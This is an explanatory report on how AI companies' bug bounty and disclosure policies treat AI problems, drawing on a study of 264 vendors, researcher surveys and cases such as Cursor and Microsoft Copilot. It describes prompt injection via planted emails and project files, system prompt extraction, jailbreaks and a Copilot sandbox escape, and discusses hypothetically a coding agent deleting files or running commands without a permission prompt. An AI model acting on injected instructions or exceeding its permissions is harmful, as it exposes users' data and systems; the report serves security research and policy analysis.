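The companies agree on B because a stranger gets private data, a kind of harm that security teams already handle. They still require different evidence. Microsoft could rate a planted email that works one time in five as Critical, while OpenAI would reject it because it works less than 50% of the time.

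Microsoft's policy on models that give harmful instructions differs less from the other companies' policies than it appears to. All four companies want to know about such cases, and none pays for them in its ordinary public bounty. Microsoft is unusual in that its security team decides whether to investigate, which may give a researcher a clearer decision than a feedback button would. If the instructions concern biological weapons and the method of getting them works across many questions, the researcher could instead apply to OpenAI's or Anthropic's private program.

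Whether Microsoft accepts Report D depends on its definition of "information integrity", which covers false content created with intent to deceive or manipulate the public. A chatbot that invents a criminal record for a real person has no such intent. Microsoft might still investigate, since it does not present its list as complete. The report would have a much stronger case if someone had found a way to make the chatbot repeat a chosen lie to other users.

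### Why the companies disagree about system prompts

In 2023, Microsoft treated system prompt extraction as a vulnerability and rated its severity by how confidential the prompt was, much as Google did that year. Microsoft's current classification no longer counts extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability, whether "by interacting with the service or otherwise". A column heading in the table for stolen user input still mentions system prompts, apparently left over from the earlier version.

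Microsoft also broadened the exclusions in its Copilot bounty. In December 2024, the program excluded hallucinations in which the model supposedly leaks its prompt, which raised the question of whether the leaked text was real. It now excludes any attack that aims to leak the prompt, even if the researcher proves that the text is authentic. Microsoft's bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for its office software, has the same exclusion.

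Microsoft does not give its reasons in the classification. Anthropic says it does not intend to stop people from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, because it publishes these prompts itself.

OpenAI's rules leave it unclear whether a leaked system prompt is in scope. Its safety program accepts vulnerabilities that expose proprietary information, which could include a system prompt that OpenAI keeps private. But the program's more specific example is information about a model's reasoning, and the security program excludes cases where the model only appears to reveal secrets. A researcher with a copy of the prompt would have to convince OpenAI that the copy was genuine and that its disclosure mattered.

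Under HackerOne's published sample severity criteria for AI bounties, an assistant that reveals a hidden system prompt is a High finding worth $5,000. An injection that changes another user's settings is also rated High. 0DIN, a Mozilla program that buys reports about other companies' models, pays $100 for extracting a system prompt and $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak. A researcher who assumed HackerOne's sample was standard across the industry would expect $5,000 for something Microsoft does not consider a vulnerability.

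These differences partly reflect business decisions about what to keep secret. There is also a good security argument for Microsoft's rule. A system prompt is a poor place to keep secrets if users can talk to the model, and blocking one extraction method will not fix a developer's mistake of putting a password there.

The rule could discourage someone who finds a real secret from reporting it. A database password in the prompt would presumably count under Microsoft's ordinary categories if it gave access to customers' data, but a researcher who reads only the exclusion might not report it. Companies could avoid this by excluding the prompt itself but accepting reports of passwords, personal data or access obtained through it. Researchers would then not have to guess whether the company considers the rest of the prompt sensitive.

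### Harm with no attacker

OpenAI is the only company of the four whose public rules clearly cover an agent that deletes files on its own. Its safety program covers potentially harmful actions by an agent and does not require that anyone caused them on purpose. Google's "rogue actions" category covers attacks that modify a victim's account or data, not an agent acting on its own. Microsoft's severity ratings for prompt injection likewise depend on what the flaw allows an attacker to do. Microsoft can classify other problems at its discretion, so a researcher could submit such a case without knowing what to expect.

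Whether Anthropic accepts a report probably depends on the permissions the user gave. Under Claude Code's documentation, users are responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands before approving them. Claude Code also has a mode that accepts edits automatically. According to the bounty policy, it can then modify any file in the current folder, and other software may run the modified files. Anthropic holds the user who turned on the mode responsible for this and does not consider it a vulnerability.

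Report E could therefore describe at least three situations. If the user had turned on automatic edits and Claude Code emptied a file in the current folder, Anthropic would probably refuse the report. If the user had approved a command without noticing that it deleted files, the user would also be responsible under the documentation. But if Claude Code deleted something outside the project folder, or ran a command without a required permission prompt, it would have crossed a boundary that Anthropic promises in its documentation, and the researcher would have a good case for a vulnerability. Even then, Anthropic might close a report about the permission prompt as a duplicate while it works on its general fix.

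Anthropic's position is reasonable when the user made an informed choice. An agent that can edit files will sometimes edit them badly, and a company cannot treat every mistake within the user's permission as a breach. However, approval is a weak safeguard if people have to give it all day. The documentation describes "prompt fatigue", the tendency to stop reading requests when there are too many, and users can approve frequently used safe commands in advance. Advance approval and automatic edits reduce the number of requests, but the user then reviews less of what the agent does.

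OpenAI's broader rule also has limits. OpenAI does not define "plausible and material harm" in its announcement or explain whether the user's approval matters, and it is unclear whether losing one afternoon's work would be enough. It pays the highest rewards for consistently reproducible problems, but an agent may delete a folder once and never do it again under the same instructions. Even at OpenAI, someone who lost files this way would have a much better chance with a report that showed which settings or requests made the deletion likely.

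## What 264 AI companies' policies accept and exclude

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic publish long, detailed rules, but most AI companies do not. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that only 48, whose reasons for exclusion were described earlier, had policies that mentioned AI problems. Piao and colleagues released the study in September 2025, revised it in January 2026, and published it at USENIX Security 2026 as *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*.

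### How the researchers collected the policies

Piao and colleagues took the 264 names from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm whose customers use the lists to choose suppliers. They did not rely on companies' own marketing because many firms call their products AI when they use very little of it. They chose nine of Gartner's categories, including providers of generative AI models, AI coding assistants and data science platforms, and counted a company that sold several kinds of product only once, under the most important kind.

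For each company, the researchers searched bug bounty platforms, the web, and a collection of security.txt files, in which websites state how to report security problems, and then checked the company's own website. They found policies for 168 companies and no reporting channel at the other 96, two of which may have shut down. The search could have missed a few channels, but someone with a bug to report would probably have missed them too.

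The researchers extracted 422 passages from the 48 companies that mentioned AI and sorted the passages by theme. To test the method, two researchers independently sorted the same 100. They scored 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. One researcher then sorted the rest. The team also found 205 changes to AI rules between 2018 and August 2025, using archived web pages and the bounty platforms' change logs.

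The study covers only what companies publish, so "accepted" in the results means only that a company's written rules list a problem as eligible. Ten companies ran private programs whose scope was visible just to invited researchers.

### Reporting channels and payment

About 40% of the companies ran a bug bounty, 16% ran a disclosure program without payment, and 8% offered only an email address or similar contact. The remaining 36% had no reporting channel. Data science and machine learning platforms lacked one most often, at 68%, compared with 8% of model providers. This gap matters less than it appears to, because outsiders can reach a public chatbot much more easily than a data platform that a company uses internally.

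Only 18% of the 264 companies mentioned AI problems in their policies. These policies were also more complete in other ways: 88% listed what was in scope, compared with 49% of the others, and 65% included a commitment about how the company would respond, compared with 31%. Mentioning AI probably did not cause the difference, since companies with experienced security teams tend to write fuller policies and update them sooner. Someone who finds an AI problem in a product from a company whose policy doesn't mention AI often has no general scope list to consult either.

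Public information about payment was even rarer. In the study, 33 bounty programs published rewards that applied to AI problems, and 20 of these paid the same rates as for ordinary bugs. Of the 13 with separate rates, nine paid more for AI problems than for most ordinary bugs of similar severity, and four paid less. Adobe pays more through its "AI Bonus Tier", which it created to attract researchers with AI skills and which pays up to $15,000 for critical vulnerabilities. No company in the study paid more for an AI problem than for its most serious ordinary vulnerabilities.

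### Which problems companies accept

The table shows how often the policies listed some of the most common problems as eligible or ineligible.

| Problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond a user's authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (stealing a model or its weights) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning (tampering with training data) | 6 | 1 |
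| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Companies accepted nearly every problem that involved access to data or theft of their own property. They mostly refused jailbreaks and hallucinations.

These counts are very small, but they are a better guide than the paper's percentages, some of which differ slightly from one passage to another. If one company that excludes jailbreaks accepted them instead, the acceptance rate would rise from 27% to 36%. One such change for hallucinations would double their acceptance rate.

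The counts also leave out every company that took no position. Ten of the 14 stated positions on prompt injection were acceptances, but at most 14 of the 264 companies had a written rule on the subject. A researcher who picked one of the 264 companies at random would have about a 4% chance of finding a policy that clearly accepted prompt injection, and about a 1% chance of finding one that clearly accepted jailbreaks.

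Sorting rules into "accepted" and "excluded" also leaves out their conditions. Five companies made exceptions to their exclusions for reports that demonstrated harm, and four for reports with reproducible results or a strong proof of concept. Some companies refused jailbreaks and prompt injections unless the attack let someone run their own code on the company's systems, a rule that could reasonably be counted as either accepting or excluding them. The prompt injection category also combines direct and indirect attacks, which Google's 2025 rules treat very differently.

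"Harmful or insecure output" is the broadest category in the table. Glean, which sells AI search for workplaces, accepts reports of "insecure output handling", an ordinary software mistake in which an application passes a model's answer to another program without checking it first. If Piao and colleagues counted such rules in this category, fewer than ten of the acceptances concern offensive or dangerous text.

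### Proactive, silent and restrictive companies

Piao and colleagues sorted all 264 companies into three profiles according to their position on AI problems.

| Profile | Group | Companies | What a researcher finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive (46) | Active supporters | 9 | Explanations and examples, often with a separate process for AI reports |
| | Integrationists | 29 | AI products or problems added to an ordinary list, with little explanation |
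| | Back channel | 8 | No reward, but a form or address for AI problems |
| Silent (115) | Own policy | 66 | No mention of AI |
| | Policy on a bounty platform | 49 | No mention of AI by the company, but AI categories on the platform's form |
| Restrictive (103) | No channel | 96 | No way to report any problem |
| | Explicit exclusion | 7 | AI products or problems ruled out |

The nine active supporters include Google, Microsoft and Meta. Companies in this group exclude many problems too, but tend to explain why. Some also help with testing. For example, the travel search company Skyscanner supplies sample questions for people checking its AI for bias.

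Integrationists usually give researchers only a list, so it matters how they treat anything missing from it. Atlassian, a maker of workplace software, stated that "AI issues not mentioned explicitly above are considered ineligible." This rule is strict, but researchers can apply it before they start work. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, by contrast told researchers that its categories were not exhaustive.

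Of the 103 companies in the "restrictive" profile, 96 have no channel for any kind of report, so the label doesn't necessarily mean they are hostile to AI reports. They may never have considered AI problems. Only seven companies explicitly refused AI reports. One was the Brazilian branch of the online bank Nubank, which described its exclusion of applications based on language models as temporary. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies without a channel publish at least an email address.

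The boundaries between the profiles are also approximate. The 46 proactive companies and the seven that refuse AI reports add up to 53, but the paper counts only 48 companies as mentioning AI.

### Why silence is ambiguous

Companies that do not mention AI form the largest profile, and their policies are the hardest to interpret. Such a company may believe that its existing rules already cover AI, may not have thought about it, or may intend to reject AI reports. In a poster about the study, Piao and colleagues describe silence as "leaving ambiguity for researchers". They note that the companies that handle the most reports, such as Google and Microsoft, have found specific AI rules necessary, and so they suspect that most companies that do not mention AI have not considered updating their policies.

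Policies that don't mention AI are just as unclear at the 49 companies that host theirs on a bounty platform. HackerOne and Bugcrowd have added AI problems to their lists of vulnerability types, using a well-known list of language model risks from the OWASP Foundation, a software security nonprofit. Someone reporting a bug can therefore choose an AI category from the platform's menu even if the company has never agreed to accept AI reports.

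Researchers cannot assume that a company refuses AI vulnerability reports just because its policy doesn't mention them. When Piao and colleagues examined the policy of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, it did not mention AI vulnerabilities. Yet Cursor had already fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code on a user's machine through prompt injection, and had published an advisory about it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61593* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a similar flaw, rated High in severity, that let an attacker use prompt injection to change Cursor's protected settings files and then run code.

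An October 2025 version of Cursor's documentation also left unclear whether a successful prompt injection counted as a vulnerability. Cursor warned that prompt injection and hallucinations could make its AI behave in unexpected and possibly malicious ways, and it gave an address for reporting vulnerabilities. Cursor let users approve certain commands in advance but said it did not consider this list a security control, so a researcher could infer that Cursor might reject a report about getting around the list.

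Cursor explained its scope more fully only after a public dispute in 2026 about a flaw that involved no AI model. According to The Hacker News' *Cursor Flaw Lets Malicious Cloned Repositories Trigger Windows Code Execution* (2026), the security company Mindgard found that opening a project folder could run a malicious program hidden in it. Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026) said the company had ruled the report out of scope because customers are responsible for the repositories, prompts, outside content and tools they bring into Cursor. It added that problems depending on malicious material already being there "generally fall outside the scope" of its bounty.

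Many indirect prompt injections depend on that kind of material, such as a project file with hidden instructions for the agent. Read literally, the rule would exclude much of what Cursor had previously treated as a vulnerability, although the word "generally" leaves room for exceptions. In August 2026, Cursor then fixed the flaw that Mindgard had reported, after ruling it out of scope. *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another report that month, which Cursor closed as "informative" after fixing the problem in three days. A company's past fixes are therefore poor evidence of what its bounty accepts, but they may be the only evidence researchers have when a policy doesn't mention a problem.

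### How the rules changed from 2018 to 2025

The earliest AI rule in the study dates from December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor put its AI product out of scope. Asana, which makes project management software, announced in 2020 that it would consider reports of prompt injection. Only three more companies changed their AI rules in 2021 and 2022.

Companies updated their AI rules more often after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Seven did so in 2023 and at least 20 in 2024, including 13 that added AI vulnerabilities to their scope. More than 15 companies, counting any that had already done so, updated their rules in the first eight months of 2025. Over the whole period, 38% of the 205 changes added to or clarified what companies accepted, and 19% concerned what they excluded. Companies usually settled their scope before their rewards. Microsoft made the most changes, mainly to its rewards.

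Piao and colleagues conclude that companies responded to AI vulnerabilities more slowly than academic researchers did. Their best example is model extraction. Researchers published the first such attack in 2016, but no company in the study explicitly accepted reports of it until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. That is a long delay for a problem that threatens companies' own property. But an attack in an academic paper may not threaten any product for years, and many of the products that companies now defend did not exist in 2016.

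Companies appear to have responded faster to prompt injection, but the evidence depends heavily on Asana. The paper dates Asana's rule to March 2020 in one passage and June 2020 in another. Both dates are surprisingly early, since prompt injection became a common topic only after ChatGPT's release. If the rule is newer than that, companies accepted prompt injection later than the paper suggests.

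The study also reports that 70% of the policy changes fell in 2023 and 2024, compared with 45% of AI incidents and 46% of academic papers. This is weak evidence of delay because the three collections cover different periods. The papers, for example, run from 2020 to 2024, so 2023 and 2024 would contain 40% of them even if the same number had been published every year.

The data end in August 2025, and several of the largest companies have changed their rules since. Google opened its AI program in October 2025, and OpenAI began accepting some abuse and safety problems in March 2026. Such changes could noticeably shift the counts for individual problems because so few companies had taken a position. The number of companies with no stated position should be more stable, since it would take dozens of updates to change it much.

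### How the rules compare with recorded incidents

Piao and colleagues compared the policies with the AI Incident Database, a public collection where journalists, researchers and members of the public report harmful events involving AI. The database held 1,130 incidents in December 2024, about 320 of which involved companies in the study whose policies mentioned AI.

Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of these incidents and misinformation another 15%, but only about 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems. Policies accepted harmful or insecure output in ten cases and hallucination in one, so at most 11 of the 264 companies (4%) accepted any of these. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave considerable attention in their rules to model theft and to inputs altered to fool a model, which together accounted for less than 10% of incidents.

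The mismatch is real, but the 41% is a share of incidents, while the 5% is a share of companies, most of which probably never appeared in the database. Incidents are concentrated at a few large firms. OpenAI alone accounted for about a fifth of the company references and 26% of those in misinformation cases, and its policy at the time put such problems "strictly out of scope". A change in OpenAI's rules would therefore matter more than changes at dozens of small companies, but its 2026 safety program still excludes hallucinations.

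The database also includes only what people notice and choose to report. Misinformation spreads in public and attracts journalists, especially when it concerns politics. A company may quietly fix a security vulnerability, or never discover that an attacker used it. Security problems are therefore probably more common than the database suggests, and the true share of discrimination and misinformation may be below 41%.

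Even an accurate count would not show that companies should pay bounties for these problems. A biased hiring tool may harm thousands of people without producing a single output that an outsider could report as a bug, and in some incidents people deliberately use a working product to deceive others. The eight back-channel companies already take reports of AI problems without paying for them. Piao and colleagues favor this kind of monitoring, combined with a plan for stopping particular users or switching off a feature when abuse becomes intolerable. They also want companies to share data with outside researchers, who could study how much harm occurs and help decide when a company should step in.

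## What unclear scope costs researchers

Most AI companies publish no position on AI problems, so researchers often start work without knowing whether anyone will accept the result. They can waste effort, lose a payment, expose themselves to legal claims, or send a report to someone who cannot act on it. Most studies of bug hunters, who look for flaws in return for rewards, concern ordinary software. The evidence on these costs in AI comes mainly from companies' written rules and from what researchers say.

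### Wasted effort

In a hypothetical case, a researcher expects to need 30 hours to document a problem in an AI assistant, and the company will pay $5,000 if it is in scope. At a 60% chance of being in scope, the expected reward is $3,000, or $100 an hour. At a 20% chance, it is $1,000, or about $33 an hour.

Suppose the researcher could instead earn $60 an hour, or $1,800 in 30 hours, by looking for ordinary web bugs. The AI work then makes sense only if the chance of being in scope is at least 36%. A researcher who puts it at 20% will look for web bugs, and the company will never see a report it might have accepted. The table shows how much more the researcher could expect to earn if the company's rules made clear in advance whether the problem was in scope.

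| Chance of being in scope | Best choice without clear rules | Expected earnings | Expected earnings with clear rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | AI problem | $3,000 | $3,720 |
| 20% | Web bugs | $1,800 | $2,440 |

If the problem has a 60% chance of being in scope, clear rules are worth $720 to the researcher, because they prevent 30 hours of wasted work if it is out of scope. Even a rule that excludes the problem helps in this case. At a 20% chance, clear rules are worth $640, because they show when AI work that the researcher would otherwise skip is worth doing. Real earnings would be lower in every case, since someone else may report the problem first or the triager may fail to reproduce it.

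Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, collected 9,942 published reports from HackerOne and found that companies had not accepted 1,400 of them, or 14%. Reasons included that the problem was outside the program's scope, had too little impact, came from a third party's software, or was behavior the company intended. In one case, a researcher reported that a website revealed where its files were stored. The problem was real, but the reviewer closed the report as "informative" because the site was out of scope.

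When the same study asked GPT-5 to judge which reports were valid, the model caught only about 28% of the rejected ones. Most mistakes by the models in the study involved out-of-scope reports that looked plausible or reports with too little text. This suggests that even a careful reader often cannot tell from a report alone whether a company will accept it.

The 14% rejection rate is probably too low for submissions in general, because companies and researchers have less reason to publish rejected reports than accepted ones. It also includes rejections for any reason, not only scope, and the reports are not specifically about AI.

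### Lost payment

Researchers may also earn less than they expected for finding a real problem, even if the company fixes it. Cursor fixed one problem but closed the report as "informative", and OpenAI's safety program has a lower maximum reward than its security program.

The most detailed evidence on how much unclear scope bothers researchers predates the AI bounties. For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023), Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues asked 56 hunters in 2019 to list what mattered to them, then had 159 hunters rate the importance of each item, and interviewed 24 people. Hunters rated slow or missing replies as the greatest of 16 challenges, followed by dissatisfaction with a company's decision, such as a reduced severity rating that led to a smaller reward. Unclear scope ranked third, level with poor support from bounty platforms.

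The study converted the ratings into scores. The chance that a hunter ranks one challenge above another is the first challenge's score divided by the sum of the two scores. Slow or missing replies, the most serious complaint, scored 0.130 and unclear scope scored 0.082, so a hunter would consider slow replies the greater challenge only about 61% of the time.

However, only 3 of the 56 hunters mentioned unclear scope when they made their own lists, while 26 mentioned dissatisfaction with decisions. Hunters may experience unclear scope mostly as an argument over a particular payment, and think of it as a separate problem only when asked. Unclear scope may also come up less often than the other problems.

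Scope was the most important factor when bug hunters chose a program. Of the 24 people interviewed, 15 preferred programs with a larger scope, mainly because they expected to find more bugs there. This doesn't show that they wanted clearer rules.

Unclear rules may also hurt some researchers more than others. Zheng and colleagues compared pairs of similar reports with different outcomes and found that reviewers tended to favor people with higher reputations on the platform. This may be because well-known researchers write better reports in ways the comparison missed. But if reputation does influence borderline decisions, a rule that leaves the decision to the reviewer puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

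### Legal exposure

A safe harbor usually covers only testing within the company's rules. If the rules don't say whether people may test a chatbot for dangerous answers, a researcher cannot be sure the safe harbor applies. The definition of good faith can also depend on scope. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quoted an Anthropic policy, from before the company opened its public bounty in May 2026, that defined good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of identifying a reportable vulnerability. Under that wording, someone studying a problem that turned out not to be reportable might have lost the protection.

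Many companies don't promise researchers safe harbor. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbor clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of the others. These percentages imply that about 54 of the 264 companies in their study, or roughly one in five, offered one. The companies that mention AI tend to have fuller policies, so the clauses may not have been written with AI in mind. Some policies also require researchers to obey the law without saying which laws. Of the policies that didn't mention AI, 36% required researchers to follow the law, and three-quarters of those named no specific law.

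Researchers also have to consider the terms of service that every user accepts. In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found that no major developer of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots, offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. According to Stanford HAI, which published the brief, the leading companies' terms prohibited outside safety research, so researchers risked losing their accounts or facing legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbor. By November 2025, however, OpenAI's safe harbor covered research on model behavior.

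A company that promises not to sue researchers may still suspend their accounts. In a talk called *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre, a lead author of the FLARE-AI paper, said that researchers fear losing their accounts, which has already happened at many companies. He said some may also worry about their chances of being hired by the companies they test. A researcher who loses access to a leading model may have to abandon a project.

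The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Someone who tests a hiring tool for bias, for example, is not looking for a security flaw in the usual sense.

HackerOne (2026) announced a safe harbor for AI research on January 20. Companies that adopt it make the usual safe harbor promises for good-faith AI research and allow limited exceptions to restrictive terms of service. The safe harbor covers tests for unintended outputs and attempts to get around a model's safety rules. HackerOne's guidelines say that a company should not decide on its own whether a researcher acted in good faith, and that it cannot withdraw the protection afterwards.

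The AI safe harbor is optional, whereas HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for ordinary security research by default in new programs. Neither one changes a program's scope, so a researcher could have permission to look for jailbreaks at a company that still refuses reports of them. That is much better than having no permission either, because a researcher who guesses wrong about scope then loses only time and money. The AI safe harbor also covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls, so an app maker cannot extend it to another company's model.

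GitHub's safe harbor covers accidental and good-faith violations of its bounty policy, so a researcher who misreads the scope doesn't automatically lose protection. GitHub also shares details of a report with an affected third party only after that party promises not to take legal action against the researcher. Other companies could adopt both terms without changing which problems they accept.

Companies have reasons to limit these promises. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends safe harbors for good-faith safety research, but only targeted ones that avoid a liability gap and require auditors to follow established best practices. A promise that excused even careless tests could leave people harmed by those tests with less recourse.

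A company's permission does not make an illegal act legal. Longpre and colleagues point out that when a model produces child sexual abuse material, even possessing or submitting the evidence may be a crime. Of the 12 reporting systems they examined, only the AI Incident Database gave reporters guidance on this.

Hunters seem to worry less about lawsuits than about most other problems. In the survey by Akgul and colleagues, legal threats ranked 15th of the 16 challenges. But a safe harbor was the fifth most important of 15 factors in choosing a program, ahead of the program's reputation. Legal threats may rank low because hunters choose companies that offer protection. The survey also reached only people who were already hunting, so it missed anyone too worried about the law to start.

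### Not knowing whom to tell

The main evidence on this problem comes from Longpre and colleagues, who compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems, run by AI developers, government bodies, incident databases and others. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including nine from AI developers, 14 academic researchers and three from bug bounty platforms.

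Many of the AI researchers interviewed did not know that reporting channels existed, particularly at OpenAI and Anthropic, or which channel applied to a given flaw. Even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC and CISA, which were better known among software security experts. Several researchers had asked the research team where to report flaws that affected more than one developer.

Researchers who know which company to contact may still not know where to send a report, because developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. OpenAI had both a form for reporting content and a security program on Bugcrowd, and both could cover the same category of problem. The survey predates OpenAI's safety bounty of March 2026, which gave researchers a third option.

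The forms also require very different amounts of information. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form had 7 fields, 4 of them required. The form for MITRE ATLAS, a project that catalogs attacks on AI systems, had 53, 15 of them required. CISA's form required the most fields, at 18 to 20. A researcher who wants to warn several organizations has to enter much of the same information each time.

Other differences affect whether a researcher wants to use a reporting system. Only 3 of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, 9 allowed public disclosure, and 8 coordinated with other organizations. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that these details were often unclear. A researcher who fears losing an account has good reason to check whether a system accepts anonymous reports before sending anything.

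Longpre and colleagues say that difficulty finding the right channel contributes to a poor reporting culture, in which people post many jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. They don't count the posts or compare them with private reports, so the link is uncertain. Some people post jailbreaks for attention, and others because company rules clearly exclude jailbreaks. For example, a researcher who knows that Google and OpenAI don't pay for jailbreaks may see little point in reporting one privately.

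### What poor reports cost companies

Unclear scope wastes the company's time too. In another invented example, a triager needs two hours to check each report. If 60% of reports are in scope, the company spends about 3.3 hours for each one it accepts. If 20% are, it spends 10 hours.

But many poor reports have nothing to do with unclear rules. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes how poor AI-written reports overwhelmed the maintainers of cURL, a networking tool that runs on billions of devices. The maintainers tried submission forms, detectors for AI-generated text and checks on reporters' reputations, but none worked well enough, and cURL stopped paying bounties. Its bounty program ended on January 31, 2026, according to *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of AI's role in 120,918 bug reports from open-source projects.

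Reports written by a program take time to check because they look convincing. Zheng and colleagues describe submissions with fabricated evidence that maintainers spent hours disproving. Clearer rules would not have stopped the people who sent them, who may never have read the rules.

Valid reports also take time. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), which examined hunters' work in 2024, notes that medium-value bugs still take resources to triage and may draw effort away from more serious ones. A company that accepted reports of every strange chatbot answer could therefore find fewer of the most serious flaws.

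*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) models this tradeoff. Its measure of the triage burden combines the cost of processing a report with the number of reports that a given amount of searching produces. A company does better with more people looking for bugs when the burden is low, but can benefit from obstacles that keep some people out when it is high enough. The threshold depends on quantities that only the model defines, so a company can't use it to decide how strict to be. But the model suggests a reason to clarify scope, because if clearer rules lead researchers to send fewer unwanted reports, the triage burden falls and the company has less need to discourage people from taking part.

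A company may still prefer to leave some rules open so that it can accept a serious problem nobody foresaw. Precise rules also attract people who do just enough to meet them, as happened with the mass-produced jailbreaks at DEF CON. A company might therefore combine specific examples with a general rule for unforeseen cases, and answer a researcher's questions before most of the work is done.

### Whether unclear scope deters reporting

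Unclear scope could plausibly deter reporting. If a researcher's chance of payment falls from 60% to 20%, other work becomes more attractive, and fear of losing an account makes the AI work even less attractive. Longpre and colleagues heard about a similar problem from security researchers who tried early versions of the new reporting form and warned that too many required questions would reduce submissions.

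None of this evidence measures how many reports companies never receive. Longpre and colleagues write that filling in several forms "likely dampens reporting", but they leave their system's effect on reporting rates to future research. They built that system to fix the problems they describe, so they have an interest in the outcome. The experts came mostly from North America and Europe, and many worked for organizations that would send or receive the reports.

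Some of the evidence comes from people who managed to report despite the difficulties. Akgul and colleagues recruited many hunters through their published bug reports, and acknowledge that they probably missed people who wanted to take part but couldn't. Surveys like theirs may therefore understate how much unclear scope deters reporting. Hunters' complaints could also overstate the effect, if those who complain most keep reporting anyway.

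The number of reports could be misleading even if companies published it. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, nobody has observed a fall in reports to cURL since it stopped paying, and good reports written with the help of AI now take its maintainers hours each day. Payment evidently matters less to some reporters than one would expect from the hourly figures above. But cURL is a well-known open-source project that many people want to help, and researchers may be less willing to work for free for a company that sells its AI products.

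Piao and colleagues call for studies of bug hunters' experiences with AI disclosure, and for comparisons of how different policies affect reporting and repairs. A company that changes its scope could start with its own records, comparing the number of valid reports and the share it rejects as out of scope before and after the change. It could then compare the results with those for a product whose rules stayed the same. It would also need to talk to people who read the rules and decided not to report, because its records don't include them.

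## Whether published categories reduce disputes

Companies that publish detailed categories for AI reports hope to have fewer arguments with researchers. When Microsoft (2025) extended its Copilot bounty to problems of moderate severity, for example, it claimed that a shared severity scale makes awards transparent and fair. The case for such a taxonomy, meaning a published set of named categories for sorting reports, rests on four premises:

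1. Disputes arise because researchers and companies define a reportable problem differently.
2. A published taxonomy gives both sides the same definition.
3. Researchers read the taxonomy and choose what to look for accordingly.
4. Triagers apply it consistently.

If all four are true, disputes should become rarer and a larger share of reports should be useful. A January 2026 dispute about Microsoft Copilot is a good test of the argument, because Microsoft had published its AI severity table more than two years earlier.

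### The Copilot reports that Microsoft closed

John Russell, a cybersecurity engineer, published a post about four problems he had found in Copilot. Microsoft had closed his reports on the grounds that they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", according to Hacking Passion's *Microsoft Patches Copilot Vulnerability That Leaked Data with One Click*. The security company TecnetOne lists the problems under three headings:

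- Direct and indirect prompt injection made Copilot reveal its system prompt.
- Copilot accepted a type of file that its upload filter should have blocked.
- Copilot ran commands in the isolated Linux environment where it executes code.

The first heading covers two kinds of injection, which may be why Russell counted four problems.

The news site BleepingComputer covered the dispute on January 6, and Mynavi News' *AIの脆弱性とは何か、Microsoftとセキュリティ研究者の間で論争に* (2026) summarizes that article in Japanese. According to the summary, Microsoft said a report may be out of scope if it breaches no security boundary, affects only the reporter's own environment, or reveals low-privilege information that Microsoft doesn't consider a vulnerability. Microsoft gave these as examples and did not say which reason applied to which report.

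Microsoft's table settles the system prompt question. By November 2024, more than a year before the dispute, it marked prompt extraction "Not in scope" no matter how confidential the prompt was. The same applies when the attack is indirect. If a planted document makes Copilot show its prompt to the person reading the document, the attacker gains nothing, and the table gives no severity rating to an injection that only influences what the model writes.

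The other two problems depend on whether Russell crossed a security boundary, a limit that a system is supposed to enforce on what each person or program can reach. The table doesn't use this term. Its ratings for prompt injection depend on whether an attacker can take another user's data or act as that user, and the published accounts of Russell's reports describe neither.

Other reports show roughly where Microsoft draws the line on running commands in Copilot. Copilot is supposed to run code in its sandbox, so running a command there doesn't by itself give anyone new access. But in April 2025, the Dutch company Eye Security found a way to run commands at the system level in Copilot Enterprise's sandbox, and Microsoft patched it, according to Windows Report's *Security Flaw in Microsoft Copilot Enterprise Let Attackers Run Code, Now Patched* (2025). Microsoft may have patched it because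 those commands had more privileges than a user should have.

A third report, *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026), described how a malicious document could lead to a sandbox escape and let an attacker question the victim's Copilot and read its answers. Microsoft fixed the underlying flaw in April 2026, two months after the report, and paid $48,000, according to Head Topics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出*. The Copilot program's highest reward is $30,000, but the flaw was in Microsoft's Azure cloud software, so a different program may have set the amount.

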